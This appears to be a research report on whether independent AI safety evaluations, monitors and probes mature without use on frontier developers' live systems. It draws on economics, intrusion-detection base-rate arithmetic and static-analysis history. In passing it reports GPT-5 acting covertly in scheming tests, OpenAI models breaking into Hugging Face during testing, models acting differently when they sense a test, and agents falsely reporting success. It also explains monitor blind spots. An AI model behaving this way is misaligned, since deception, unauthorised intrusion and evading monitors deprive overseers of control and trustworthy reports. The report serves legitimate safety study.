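# How independent AI safety tools mature when frontier developers do not use them in production

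## The tools, their makers and the question

AI safety tools are software and test procedures for finding out what an AI model can do, monitoring what it does, and examining how it computes its answers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), build many such tools for their own use. Nonprofits, smaller companies and government institutes build them too. A tool counts as independent if the organisation that builds and controls it is neither a frontier developer nor owned by one.

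The safety tools that frontier developers run in production, meaning on the live systems that serve their customers or staff, are mostly their own. Independent tools are mostly used in research, in tests before a model's release, and at ordinary businesses. The question is whether independent tools can still mature this way, with makers finding out how often a tool errs, what it costs and where it breaks without ever seeing it at work on a frontier developer's live systems.

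### Three kinds of tool

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. The company Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations of whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could and would act covertly or deceptively. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, GPT-5 did so in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about what the tests were for. The software that runs such tests is also a tool, and the best-known example is Inspect, a free toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for setting up repeatable tests, scoring them and keeping the logs.

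A monitor reads a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and flags or blocks harmful ones. Much current work on monitors concerns agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or calling other programs. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on one task. Apollo's monitor Watcher rates the severity of a coding agent's proposed actions from 1 to 10 and blocks those above a threshold. It should therefore let the agent run a program's tests but stop it from sending private data to the public internet.

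An interpretability tool examines a model's internal computations to explain or change its behaviour. Silico, from the company Goodfire, breaks a model down into features, which are internal patterns that a person can interpret, so its user can see which features contribute to a prediction. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect one property, such as a harmful request. A developer that runs a probe on every incoming request is using it as a monitor, so a probe can be both an interpretability tool and a monitor.

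### Who makes them

METR is a nonprofit that measures how capable and dangerous frontier models are. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments, and these companies have also given it access to models. Transluce, also a nonprofit, is led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. It studies model behaviour and makes Docent, a program for analysing what agents did.

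Apollo Research specialises in scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. It began under a nonprofit sponsor and then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It now sells Watcher alongside its research. Goodfire is a startup that works solely on interpretability and lists the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. Anthropic is one of its backers, and OpenAI explored buying it, according to The Information's November 2026 article *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. This report still counts Goodfire's tools as independent because Anthropic backs the company but does not own it.

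UK AISI is the most important government body for tools because it publishes the ones it builds for its own evaluations. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed code to one of these tools, Inspect. Smaller organisations specialise in particular risks. SecureBio writes tests of biological knowledge, while Irregular and Gray Swan work on the overlap between AI and computer security.

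### Three levels of use

The claim that a developer has "adopted" an outside tool can mean any of three things, and most disputes about adoption come from confusing them.

Outside testing, in which the tool's maker or another outsider runs the tool on a developer's model, has been common for years. Apollo's published list has 16 entries between August 2024 and July 2026, twelve for OpenAI releases, three for Anthropic's and one for Meta's, although Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that testers received early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and that several organisations also received the model's written reasoning. Some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now get days where they used to get weeks, and researchers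 often share a single connection with a cap on its use. A maker learns from this work whether its test runs and how the model scores, but nothing about false alarms among a million customers' ordinary requests.

Research use is a step closer. The developer's staff, or the maker's staff working inside the company, run the tool on models in training or under study. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Goodfire is an example. According to the text that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to monitor and debug training runs, and the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

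In live use, the tool runs continuously on production traffic, so a false alarm interrupts someone's work and a miss lets the harm through. Anthropic has its own monitor at this level, called auto mode, which decides whether the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may take the next action.

Apollo's work shows how easily the levels can be confused. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* records that Apollo ran a pilot campaign to find weaknesses in auto mode. Apollo therefore works with Anthropic on monitoring, but in this case it was an outside tester of Anthropic's in-house tool. Watcher works with both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and any business can install it, so it can monitor a frontier model's actions live even if the model's developer hasn't adopted it.

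Evaluations fit the scheme less well because they are planned tests and don't run on live traffic. An evaluation comes closest to live use when a developer relies on it for training or release decisions and later compares the result with how the model behaved when customers used it.

### What maturity means

A tool is mature to the extent that its error rates, costs and limits are known and acceptable under real conditions, regardless of its popularity or age. Six aspects of maturity can be checked, and they take a different form for tools that monitor a running model than for tests.

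| Criterion | Monitor or probe | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on real data | Harmful cases missed and harmless ones flagged, on actual traffic | How well the result predicts what the model does after release |
| Cost | Extra computing per task | Computing and expert hours per model tested |
| Delay | Waiting time before each reply or action | Time from getting access to having a result |
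| Coverage | Share of deployments and kinds of harm it sees | Share of the important risks that have a test |
| Known failure modes | Documented ways to evade it | Documented ways to cheat on it or to recognise it as a test |
| Upkeep | Who retunes it when models and attacks change | Who replaces tasks that models have outgrown |

A tool can look excellent on one measure of error and be close to useless on another. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a tool wrongly flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A tool with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision if the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is low. Suppose a monitor catches 93% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions contain 100 harmful ones. The monitor catches 93 of those and raises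 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is just under 1%. If one action in 100 is harmful, the same monitor has a precision of about 48%. Nobody can calculate a monitor's precision from its error rates without knowing the base rate where it will run.

The origin of the test data matters for the same reason. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports a catch rate of 92.9% for severe failures and an added cost of 3–5%. Apollo measured the catch rate on failures it had planted in recorded sessions and estimated the cost from its own staff's coding work. These figures are useful, and many makers publish less. It is unclear how well they would hold on another organisation's traffic, because that traffic may differ from the data on which the tool was built, a problem known as distribution shift.

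### The claim and three rivals

The claim is that independent safety tools stay immature as long as no frontier developer uses them in production. It combines two ideas that are better considered separately.

Live use produces deployment feedback (false alarms, missed cases, costs, complaints) that planned tests do not. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that a safety company with paying customers gets real-world data that it would otherwise struggle to obtain, and can use it to understand actual failures and test its methods on a larger scale.

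The other idea is that only frontier developers can supply the feedback that counts. Hobbhahn does not argue for this, and its best support is the timing of the worst failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on their own initiative during safety testing. A tool used only at ordinary businesses cannot record an event like that because it monitors models only after their release.

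Three other explanations compete with the claim.

**Other users can supply the feedback.** This is closer to Hobbhahn's own position. He expects that a company can solve a problem many customers have, such as agents leaking private data, and apply the lessons to the rarer failures that worry safety researchers. He also calls this transfer a load-bearing assumption, and says it has not yet been verified in practice for monitoring, where he thinks the case is most obvious. Inspect supports this view. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* reports that Inspect's developers often had new features ready the morning after a request, and Apollo gave up its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. But Inspect improved as software for running tests, which any competent user can judge. It is much harder for a customer to tell whether a monitor catches a rare kind of sabotage.

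**The science is the bottleneck.** On this view, more exposure would help little because nobody knows how to build the tool properly yet. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model was apparently talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Steinhardt told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this.

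But that evidence also gives a tool's makers more reason to want live traffic. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, live traffic shows their ordinary behaviour. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, draws roughly this conclusion and wants auditors to sample models that do not think they are being watched. Steinhardt is unconvinced, because random samples of past conversations do not reveal new problems before they happen.

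Developers may leave outside tools alone because the tools are immature. A company with millions of users has good reason to refuse a monitor whose false-positive rate on the company's own traffic is unknown. This explanation is compatible with the claim that tools stay immature because developers don't use them. If both are true, they form a loop in which a tool with unknown error rates stays out of production, so its makers never learn those rates. The practical disagreement is then over whether to break the loop by opening live systems to unproven tools or by proving the tools somewhere else first.

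The explanations predict different things. If gaps in the science are the main obstacle, the developers' own tools should show the same basic failures even after months of live use. If use by ordinary customers is enough for a tool to mature, a tool with many such customers should eventually perform as well as the developers' own. If maturity mainly leads to adoption, rather than the reverse, a tool's measured error rates should be low before a developer adopts it and improve little afterwards.

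### How far the premise holds in December 2026

All of this assumes that frontier developers do not run independent tools in production. The assumption would plainly be false for outside testing, as the Apollo list shows. It is partly false for research use, and increasingly so. According to UK AISI, frontier labs were already among the roughly 50 contributors to Inspect in 2024, and people seldom write code for a toolkit they do not use.

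Live use is harder to establish because developers rarely disclose which tools they run, and the tools' makers may not be free to disclose it either. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outside tester's work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Assessors who see internal systems also face limits. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. The conclusion that developers don't use these tools therefore rests partly on a lack of disclosure, and a developer could be running an outside monitor today without the public knowing.

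The first announced programmes for embedded evaluators date from autumn 2026. These evaluators are outside assessors who work within a developer and have access to some of its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team on October 15, and OpenAI named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors on November 16. OpenAI's initial assessments cover models in training and internal use, so they allow some outside tools to be used for research but leave customer traffic to the company's own systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff may use some of their own tools on the models available to them for six weeks starting in early December.

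## What a safety tool learns from live use

Staying off live traffic hurts independent tools to the extent that their makers would find things there that they could not put into a good test set. Economists and management researchers studied the same problem in jet engines and factory machines before it arose for AI, and a computer security researcher worked out the arithmetic of rare events that now applies to monitors.

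### Learning by using

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg used the phrase "learning by using" for improvements that people discover only by operating a finished product. In learning by doing, an older idea, manufacturers get better at making something by making more of it. In *Learning by using* (1983), Rosenberg treats innovation as several kinds of learning and focuses on minor improvements because they determine how much productivity growth a major invention can generate.

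One of Rosenberg's examples, cited by Eric von Hippel (1994) in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, is a jet engine whose maintenance cost had fallen to 30% of its initial level after a decade of use. But according to extracts from Rosenberg's book in the blog post *trail-blazers generally go bankrupt* (2022), maintenance costs for Pratt & Whitney's JT3D engine rose in the first year because parts wore out too fast. The engine ran too hot for its lubricants, which its designers had not anticipated. A safety tool's results could likewise look worse in its first months of production than in tests, even though its makers are learning the most then.

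Some of this learning stays with the users, who find better ways to operate the product, and the rest reaches the maker, who then changes the product. Mukoyama (2005), in *Rosenberg's "Learning by Using" and Technology Diffusion*, models the part that reaches the maker. In his model, the producer learns from users' experience and improves the machines, and better communication makes them spread faster. The makers of an independent tool need this feedback from users. If a developer ran an outside monitor, retuned it privately and reported nothing, it would learn a great deal, but almost none of that would reach the monitor's makers.

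Von Hippel, a management professor at MIT, explains why makers cannot simply ask users what they know. He calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to move, measured by the extra cost of getting it to a given place in a form that a given person can use. Some knowledge is sticky because nobody has put it into words. One scientist gave the example of a copied gravitational-wave detector that might fail because nobody mentioned that a technician always weighed down the glued parts with a physics journal. Information may also be sticky because the recipient lacks the skills to use it or because the owner charges for access. On this definition, a confidentiality clause makes a file sticky even if copying it costs nothing.

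Moving knowledge is expensive even between willing partners. Von Hippel cites a study of 26 international technology transfers in which the transfer itself took 2% to 59% of project costs, with an average of 19%. He therefore expects people to solve problems where the information that costs most to move is located. In *Economics of Product Development by Users*, von Hippel (1998) acknowledges that specialists see more problems of one kind and get better at solving them, but he argues that the cost of moving local information shifts work away from them.

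Mowery and Rosenberg examined the projects of three independent research contractors between 1900 and 1940. Most of the projects needed little knowledge specific to the client, and Mowery and Rosenberg inferred that clients had kept projects that needed more of it in their own laboratories. If AI safety follows this pattern, independent makers should do best with tools that work much the same everywhere, such as Inspect, and worst with tools that need retuning for each developer's systems.

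### Problems found after installation

In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied two machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One, the profiler, used a laser to check tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards. The other, the placer, was a robot arm with a camera that set electronic components on those dots. The profiler had been in service for 18 months and the placer for two years when the researchers began collecting data. They counted every problem that had come up after installation, was serious enough to merit repair and had a known cause.

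There were 27 such problems. Users or developers knew about five of them before installation. The other 22 surprised both groups, and factory staff were always the first to notice.

The placer's camera, for example, had to find metal patterns on the surface of each board. It worked well on the sample boards the factory had sent to the laboratory, which were green. In the factory it sometimes failed, and the engineers who came to investigate found that it could not pick out the patterns on light yellow boards. Factory staff knew that the boards varied in colour but did not know that this would interest the developers, and the developers had not thought to ask.

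For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre then worked out where the information that would have prevented it was located while the engineers were designing the machine.

| Where the information was | Problems |
|---|---|
| In the factory, but the designers did not know it | 5 |
| In the designers' hands, but they did not see that it mattered | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: users created it later by working with the machine | 5 |
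| Nowhere yet: other engineers created it later by changing the production process | 2 |

The ten cases in which the designers already had the information are the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to write a complete test set. The placer's designers knew that components would land on soft mounds of solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape because real solder would have brought the laboratory under costly rules on hazardous materials. So they never saw components slip sideways off the mounds, which happened as soon as the factory used the machine.

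Some months after the profiler was installed, engineers working on another part of the process made a plastic coating on the boards slightly thinner for unrelated reasons. More of the laser light then passed through the coating and bounced off metal inside the board, which made the measurements unreliable. A monitor can become unreliable in the same way whenever a developer changes its model, the model's tools or the format of its logs.

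Von Hippel and Tyre think that engineers could foresee more problems in a stable factory through better simulation and systematic fault analysis, but that this would be expensive. A board has a great many properties, and its colour mattered only once the designers chose that particular camera. The researchers see little chance of predicting changes that other people decide on later.

The study covers two machines at one company and relies largely on people's memories, although the researchers interviewed users and engineers separately and used plant records where they could. It is most useful here because the makers and users had the same employer, so no contract or trade secret kept the developers from learning about yellow boards. A frontier developer's in-house team should therefore expect surprises too, but it has the advantage of being able to go and look at them.

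Direct inspection was hard to replace. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, analysed the same 27 problems and found only two that engineers had understood without inspecting anything themselves. The engineers travelled between the laboratory and the factory 61 times, although each trip took two to three hours by car. On 87% of these visits, they mainly observed or experimented rather than working out ideas with colleagues.

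In one case users kept complaining that the placer was drifting out of position. The engineer concluded over the telephone that they were programming it incorrectly. When he finally visited, he immediately saw two loose screws on the camera head. The users could easily have checked the screws, but he had no reason to ask until he saw them. An outside maker who receives monthly counts of false alarms, without the cases behind them, is in much the same position as the engineer was on the telephone.

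### Inputs that the test set lacks

A tool's measured error rates hold for new cases only if those cases resemble the test cases. When they don't, the problem is called distribution shift, and it can take several forms. The inputs may look different, as when probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones. The share of harmful cases may differ even though each case looks familiar. Or the correct answer may change while the input stays the same. For example, deleting a database is routine in a disposable test copy but a disaster on a company's live system. The tool's maker can spot unfamiliar inputs in raw records, but needs someone who knows what happened afterward to notice that the correct answers have changed.

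Live use is valuable partly because it leads to better tests. It reveals cases that a tool's makers did not anticipate, and anyone can then add those cases to the test set. Much of that value may come early. Von Hippel and Tyre report that most of the mismatches already present at installation were found within a month, while later changes kept causing new problems. If the same is true of AI tools, a short trial on live traffic would teach their makers a lot, but the lessons would soon be out of date because developers release new models every few months.

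### Base rates and precision

The designers of a test set choose how many harmful and harmless cases to include. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for AI misbehaviour, scores each monitor on its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Neither score depends on the mix of cases, but precision does:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

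Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of harmful actions. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms, and its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is about 0.1%. With a rate of 0.001%, it raises about 10 false alarms, and its precision is about 49%. Detecting every harmful action would raise that precision only to 50%, but if 100 of the million actions were harmful, it would be about 90%.

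Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about programs that search computer records for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a million records a day and two intrusions, each affecting 10 records. Even if the program detected every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At that false-positive rate, cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower the share of correct alarms only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor. He did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more harmless records without a matching increase in attacks.

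Some researchers now build an assumed base rate into their tests of AI monitors. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of cases are unethical and requires a monitor to catch at least 75% of them with a precision of at least 70%. None of the tested models met both requirements. An 8% base rate is also very high for something like deliberate sabotage. A monitor that barely met both requirements would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%, so if one action in 100,000 were harmful, only about one in 3,700 of its alarms would be correct.

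Live traffic makes these assumptions unnecessary. A maker who checks a few hundred alarms from a running monitor can directly estimate its precision. Because almost every action is harmless, the share of actions that trigger a false alarm is very close to the false-positive rate.

### How many cases a low error rate takes to show

A false-positive rate of 0.001% is difficult to demonstrate, let alone achieve. The usual guide is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons reporting operations without complications. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarm in n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After n such cases without a false alarm, the makers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher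 than about 3/n. The approximation works for n above 30.

To show that a tool's false-alarm rate is below 0.001%, its makers need about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarm, or about 470,000 with one. Live use can easily supply that many cases. A company that runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, with 300 actions in each, produces 300,000 actions.

Those actions are not independent, however. One unusual project can trigger the same false alarm hundreds of times, so sessions from a single team are weaker evidence than the same number of sessions from many companies. Retuning the monitor also restarts the count, because the earlier cases tested a different version.

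Live use produces harmful cases far more slowly than harmless ones. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions, its makers need to test it on about 300 harmful actions without a miss. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, collecting that many takes about 30 million actions, and someone has to identify the harmful ones without relying on the monitor.

An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such limits out of caution can go wrong when they use them in later decisions. It recommends combining the data with what is already known. For a monitor, that would include the results of any attacks its makers had staged.

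### Staff, delay, attackers and outcomes

At five minutes each, 10,000 false alarms would take one person about 830 hours to check. A tool's makers can calculate that in advance, but not when staff will stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. He also repeated old advice that intruders should enter during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

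The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a simple detector for AI agents that report success on a task they have failed. When the detector flagged 10% of records for human review, it found 72% of these failures, compared with 13% for the strongest AI model used as a judge. Half of its flags were wrong, which is tolerable in a tool that helps reviewers decide where to look first, but not in one that acts without review. The detector also benefited from how common the failures were, at about 7% of all records, a rate calculated from the published figures.

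Makers can measure a tool's delay and computing use in a laboratory, but only users can show how much they will tolerate. A one-second check on every action adds more than eight minutes to a task with 500 actions. Similarly, in the factory study, the placer's designers and operators both assumed that operators would correct a component's position by typing in new coordinates. But operators had to make corrections so often that they switched to an obscure command several layers down in a menu, and then asked for a more convenient one.

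The attacks in a test set are also fixed, whereas people attacking a live system change their methods when something blocks them. Axelsson expected wider use of intrusion detection to lead to more attacks on the detectors themselves.

All these measurements depend on someone finding out which cases were really harmful. Live use provides that information when a reviewer investigates an alarm, a customer complains about a blocked request, or a security team traces a breach through the logs. Makers can then use the confirmed cases to retrain the tool and extend its tests.

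### Whose traffic is needed

Much of this feedback could come from any organisation that uses AI agents seriously.

| Type of feedback | From any organisation's live traffic | Only from a frontier developer's |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | The rate of harm at that organisation | Rates for unreleased models and across all of the developer's customers |
| Unforeseen inputs | Unfamiliar languages, file types and ways of working | Training runs, experimental agents and the developer's internal software |
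| Cost of false alarms | How many alarms its staff will check | How the developer's own reviewers cope with its volume |
| Delay and expense | What its users accept | What is affordable across the developer's whole service |
| Adversaries | Attacks on that organisation | Attackers who spread their attempts over many customer accounts |
| Confirmed outcomes | Its own leaks, damage and complaints | Investigations of internal incidents and banned accounts |

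Lessons about what staff and users will tolerate probably carry over best from one organisation to another. A toolmaker with a hundred varied customers may know more about unforeseen inputs than a developer that runs a monitor only on its own employees' work. Base rates carry over worst, so a toolmaker can reuse its measurement method at a new site but must remeasure the rates there.

Incidents during a developer's own testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are the strongest reason to want a frontier developer's traffic. Probes are also difficult because they need access to a model's internal activity, which normally only the developer can provide for a closed model. Open-weight models and other substitutes can partly replace that access. The claim that tools need use by frontier developers to mature is therefore much stronger for monitors of internal research and probes on closed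 models than for a tool that stops coding agents from leaking a customer's data.

### What live use does not reveal

All 22 surprises in the factory study came to light because the machine visibly performed badly. Von Hippel and Tyre regard these "obvious symptoms" as the particular contribution of field use. A monitor that misses a harmful action may produce no symptom. The agent keeps working and nobody complains, so the monitor's makers have no sign that anything went wrong.

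When harmful actions are rare, a lack of alarms is weak evidence that a monitor works. By Axelsson's arithmetic, in the example with 10 harmful actions in a million, an action that triggers no alarm has a 99.999% chance of being harmless even if the monitor detects no harmful actions. Checking a random sample barely helps. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 of the actions that a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate let through. If the monitor detects 95% of harmful actions, reviewers have about a 0.5% chance of finding one that it missed. If it detects none, the chance is still only about 10%.

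Live records can also mislead a tool's makers. Some intrusion detectors learn a user's normal behaviour automatically, and Axelsson points out that an attacker could gradually train such a system to treat his activities as normal. Retraining a monitor on unflagged traffic carries a similar risk, because every harmful action it missed enters the training data as an example of harmless behaviour.

Harms that have not happened yet leave no records. By the rule of three, a million independent agent tasks without a catastrophe are compatible with a true rate of up to three per million, or up to 3,000 catastrophes in a billion tasks. This bound applies only to the models and conditions that produced the records, and a more capable model could behave differently from its first day in use. Von Hippel and Tyre call learning by doing the default strategy, but they expect designers to spend more on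 anticipating failures when failures are more serious, as the designers of nuclear power plants do.

Makers can get around part of the problem by planting harmful cases, as Apollo did in recorded sessions when it measured Watcher's catch rate. Because makers know which cases they planted, they can find misses that would go unnoticed in ordinary traffic, but only for the kinds of harm they have thought of. Planting cases in live traffic would also test whether tired reviewers notice the alarms. A developer would need to trust an outside maker more to allow this than to run its monitor, since the maker would be staging attacks on the developer's working systems.

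## How security tools changed once real users ran them

Computer security has the longest record of outside tools reaching real users or failing to reach them. Most of the evidence concerns intrusion detectors, which look for signs of a break-in, and static analysers, which read a program's code without running it and report likely errors.

Researchers in static analysis usually use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of a tool's reports that are wrong. A tool with a 20% false-positive rate in this sense has 80% precision, whatever share of correct code it flags.

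### What broke outside the laboratory

Coverity started as a Stanford University research tool that looked for coding errors, such as locking a shared resource and never unlocking it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) recall that as researchers they would write some checks, run them over a few million lines of code (typically Linux), count the errors and publish. When they turned the tool into a product in 2002, they thought it needed only "a pretty box".

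Coverity's first method for finding a customer's code failed early on. The tool recorded the commands that built the customer's program from its source code, then ran them again with Coverity's checker in place of the compiler. This worked in the laboratory and for a few early customers. Then a large customer called to ask why they had to reinstall Linux after running the tool. The customer's software had printed a directory name in an unusual format, which Coverity's script misread as blank. As a result, the script moved to the top of the file system, where a routine clean-up command deleted everything. Coverity switched to intercepting every request that the build process made to the operating system.

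Reading the code was just as hard, because customers' compilers accepted code that broke the rules of the language. If a file that all the others included had one illegal line, Coverity's tool could read nothing. The company put some of its best engineers on this problem full time and bought obsolete compilers on eBay. By early 2009 it had made more than 400 changes to the software that reads C code, each for a construct that nobody had anticipated. A group that mostly checked Linux was unlikely to encounter these constructs.

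Customers also changed what the tool looked for. They tended to label reports that confused them as false. Once more than about 30% of reports were false, people ignored the tool and began dismissing real errors too, so Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established checks. For many years Coverity left out checks for errors between parts of a program that run at the same time, because it could not explain these errors to many users, even though the tool could find them without much difficulty. In some respects the product fell behind the research version, although its methods for suppressing false reports became far more sophisticated.

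Customers' use of the tool clearly caused these changes, since Bessey and colleagues trace many of them to particular customers. They do warn against drawing lessons from a single company. The tool became able to run almost anywhere, and its users came to trust it. The evidence that it also missed fewer errors is much weaker. When Coverity had to choose, it usually preferred fewer false reports to more errors found. A fault in the research version had once made it ignore most uses of arrays (a basic way of storing lists) for more than nine months. Similar subtle faults were still hard to find in the product because Coverity could not see its customers' code.

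Some customers objected when the tool improved. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when a new version raised the total to 3,600, and the manager in charge was furious. Bessey and colleagues therefore tried to keep changes in the tool's results below 5% per release. Businesses that buy AI monitors could put the same pressure on the makers. A maker that responded to every complaint might end up with a popular monitor that raised few alerts but was no better at catching rare sabotage.

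### When and where people see an alarm

Infer, a static analyser that finds crashes and memory errors in mobile apps, grew out of academic research and a start-up called Monoidics, which Facebook bought in 2013. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that when Facebook first ran Infer every night on its whole Android app, the team picked 20 to 30 issues and assigned them to the developers best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none of these issues, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

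The team then made Infer comment on each code change while other programmers reviewed it. Developers now fixed more than 70% of the issues, although the analysis and the share of false reports were the same. They explained that an overnight report forced them to drop their current work and recall other code, which might not be theirs, while a comment during review concerned the code they were already discussing.

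Timing may not account for the whole difference. The overnight runs covered old code, and errors that have survived testing and months of use tend to matter less. The review comments normally covered only new problems. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google's developers judged 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the company's codebase. But even a perfect laboratory measurement of Infer's accuracy would not have predicted that developers would ignore the overnight list.

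Facebook's engineers also changed what the Infer team was trying to build. The team had spent ten months on a way to prove that a program contained no data races, errors in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. Then engineers who were about to restructure the Android app asked for help sooner than the team had planned. The team gave up on proving that programs had no data races and built a faster tool, RacerD, which led to more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018.

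Infer is strong evidence that live use improves a tool, but it stopped being independent when Facebook bought its maker. Google's experience with FindBugs is a better test because FindBugs remained independent. Two academics, William Pugh and David Hovemeyer, built this free analyser for Java programs, and it had been downloaded more than a million times by 2012 (Pugh 2012, *Effective use of FindBugs in large software development efforts*). A small team at Google worked with Pugh to introduce it there, but failed three times.

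In 2006 the team ran FindBugs every night and put the results on a dashboard that few engineers visited. It then began filing reports by hand, and in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week working through the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed reports on 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. By Pugh's figures, engineers said in more than 81% of the reviews that the code must or should change. He also acknowledged that the mistakes, though real, weren't causing problems in production.

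Google's last attempt put FindBugs warnings into code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. Developers lost confidence because of false reports, and colleagues with different personal settings saw different warnings for the same code. Google dropped the feature in 2011 when it replaced its review software. FindBugs had Google's large codebase to run on and its creator worked with Google's staff, yet in January 2018 it was still a command-line program that few Google engineers used.

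Google applied what it learned to its own tools, above all Tricorder, a platform that runs many analysers and shows their results during code review. Google counts a report as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action, even if the report is correct. It allows up to 10% effective false positives for checks shown in review, and none for checks that stop a program from compiling. Reviewers can click "Not useful" on any report, which sends a complaint to the analyser's owners. If the ratio of "Not useful" clicks to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%, the Tricorder team turns the analyser off until its owners improve it.

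One check warned programmers when they gave a certain function too many values. It was right every time, but it drew about one complaint a week because programmers did not realise that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added this fact to the warning and the complaints stopped. By January 2018, Google's reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. Sadowski and colleagues admit that they first chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, but similar systems at other companies use the same limit.

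Clicks can't reveal errors that an analyser misses. Facebook's in-house tool Zoncolan traces how untrusted data could reach sensitive parts of its website. To find some of the security flaws that Zoncolan missed, Facebook compared the tool's reports with flaws found in manual reviews and by outsiders it had invited to look for them. It found about 11 that Zoncolan should have caught. An AI developer could check a monitor in the same way, but only against harms that someone had noticed without the monitor.

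### Astrée and Airbus

Astrée is the closest case of an outside tool maturing through one demanding partner. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building it in late 2001 to prove that C programs contain no run-time errors, such as division by zero. According to Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE*, Airbus had already evaluated the existing tools. Ordinary bug finders were of little use to Airbus because its flight software contained very few bugs, and the company lacked the resources to investigate many false alarms or hire highly trained specialists.

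Astrée calculates a range of values that each variable could take, and it is designed to err on the wide side. If the range for a divisor includes zero, for example, it raises an alarm. It therefore never misses an error of the kinds it covers, but it raises false alarms when its ranges are too wide. The makers' main task was to narrow the ranges without excluding any value that could occur.

Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, first ran their analyser on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back through the code to find where a range had become too wide, changed the analyser and ran it again. One change often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms. On their main program of 132,000 lines, the number of false alarms fell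 from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program.

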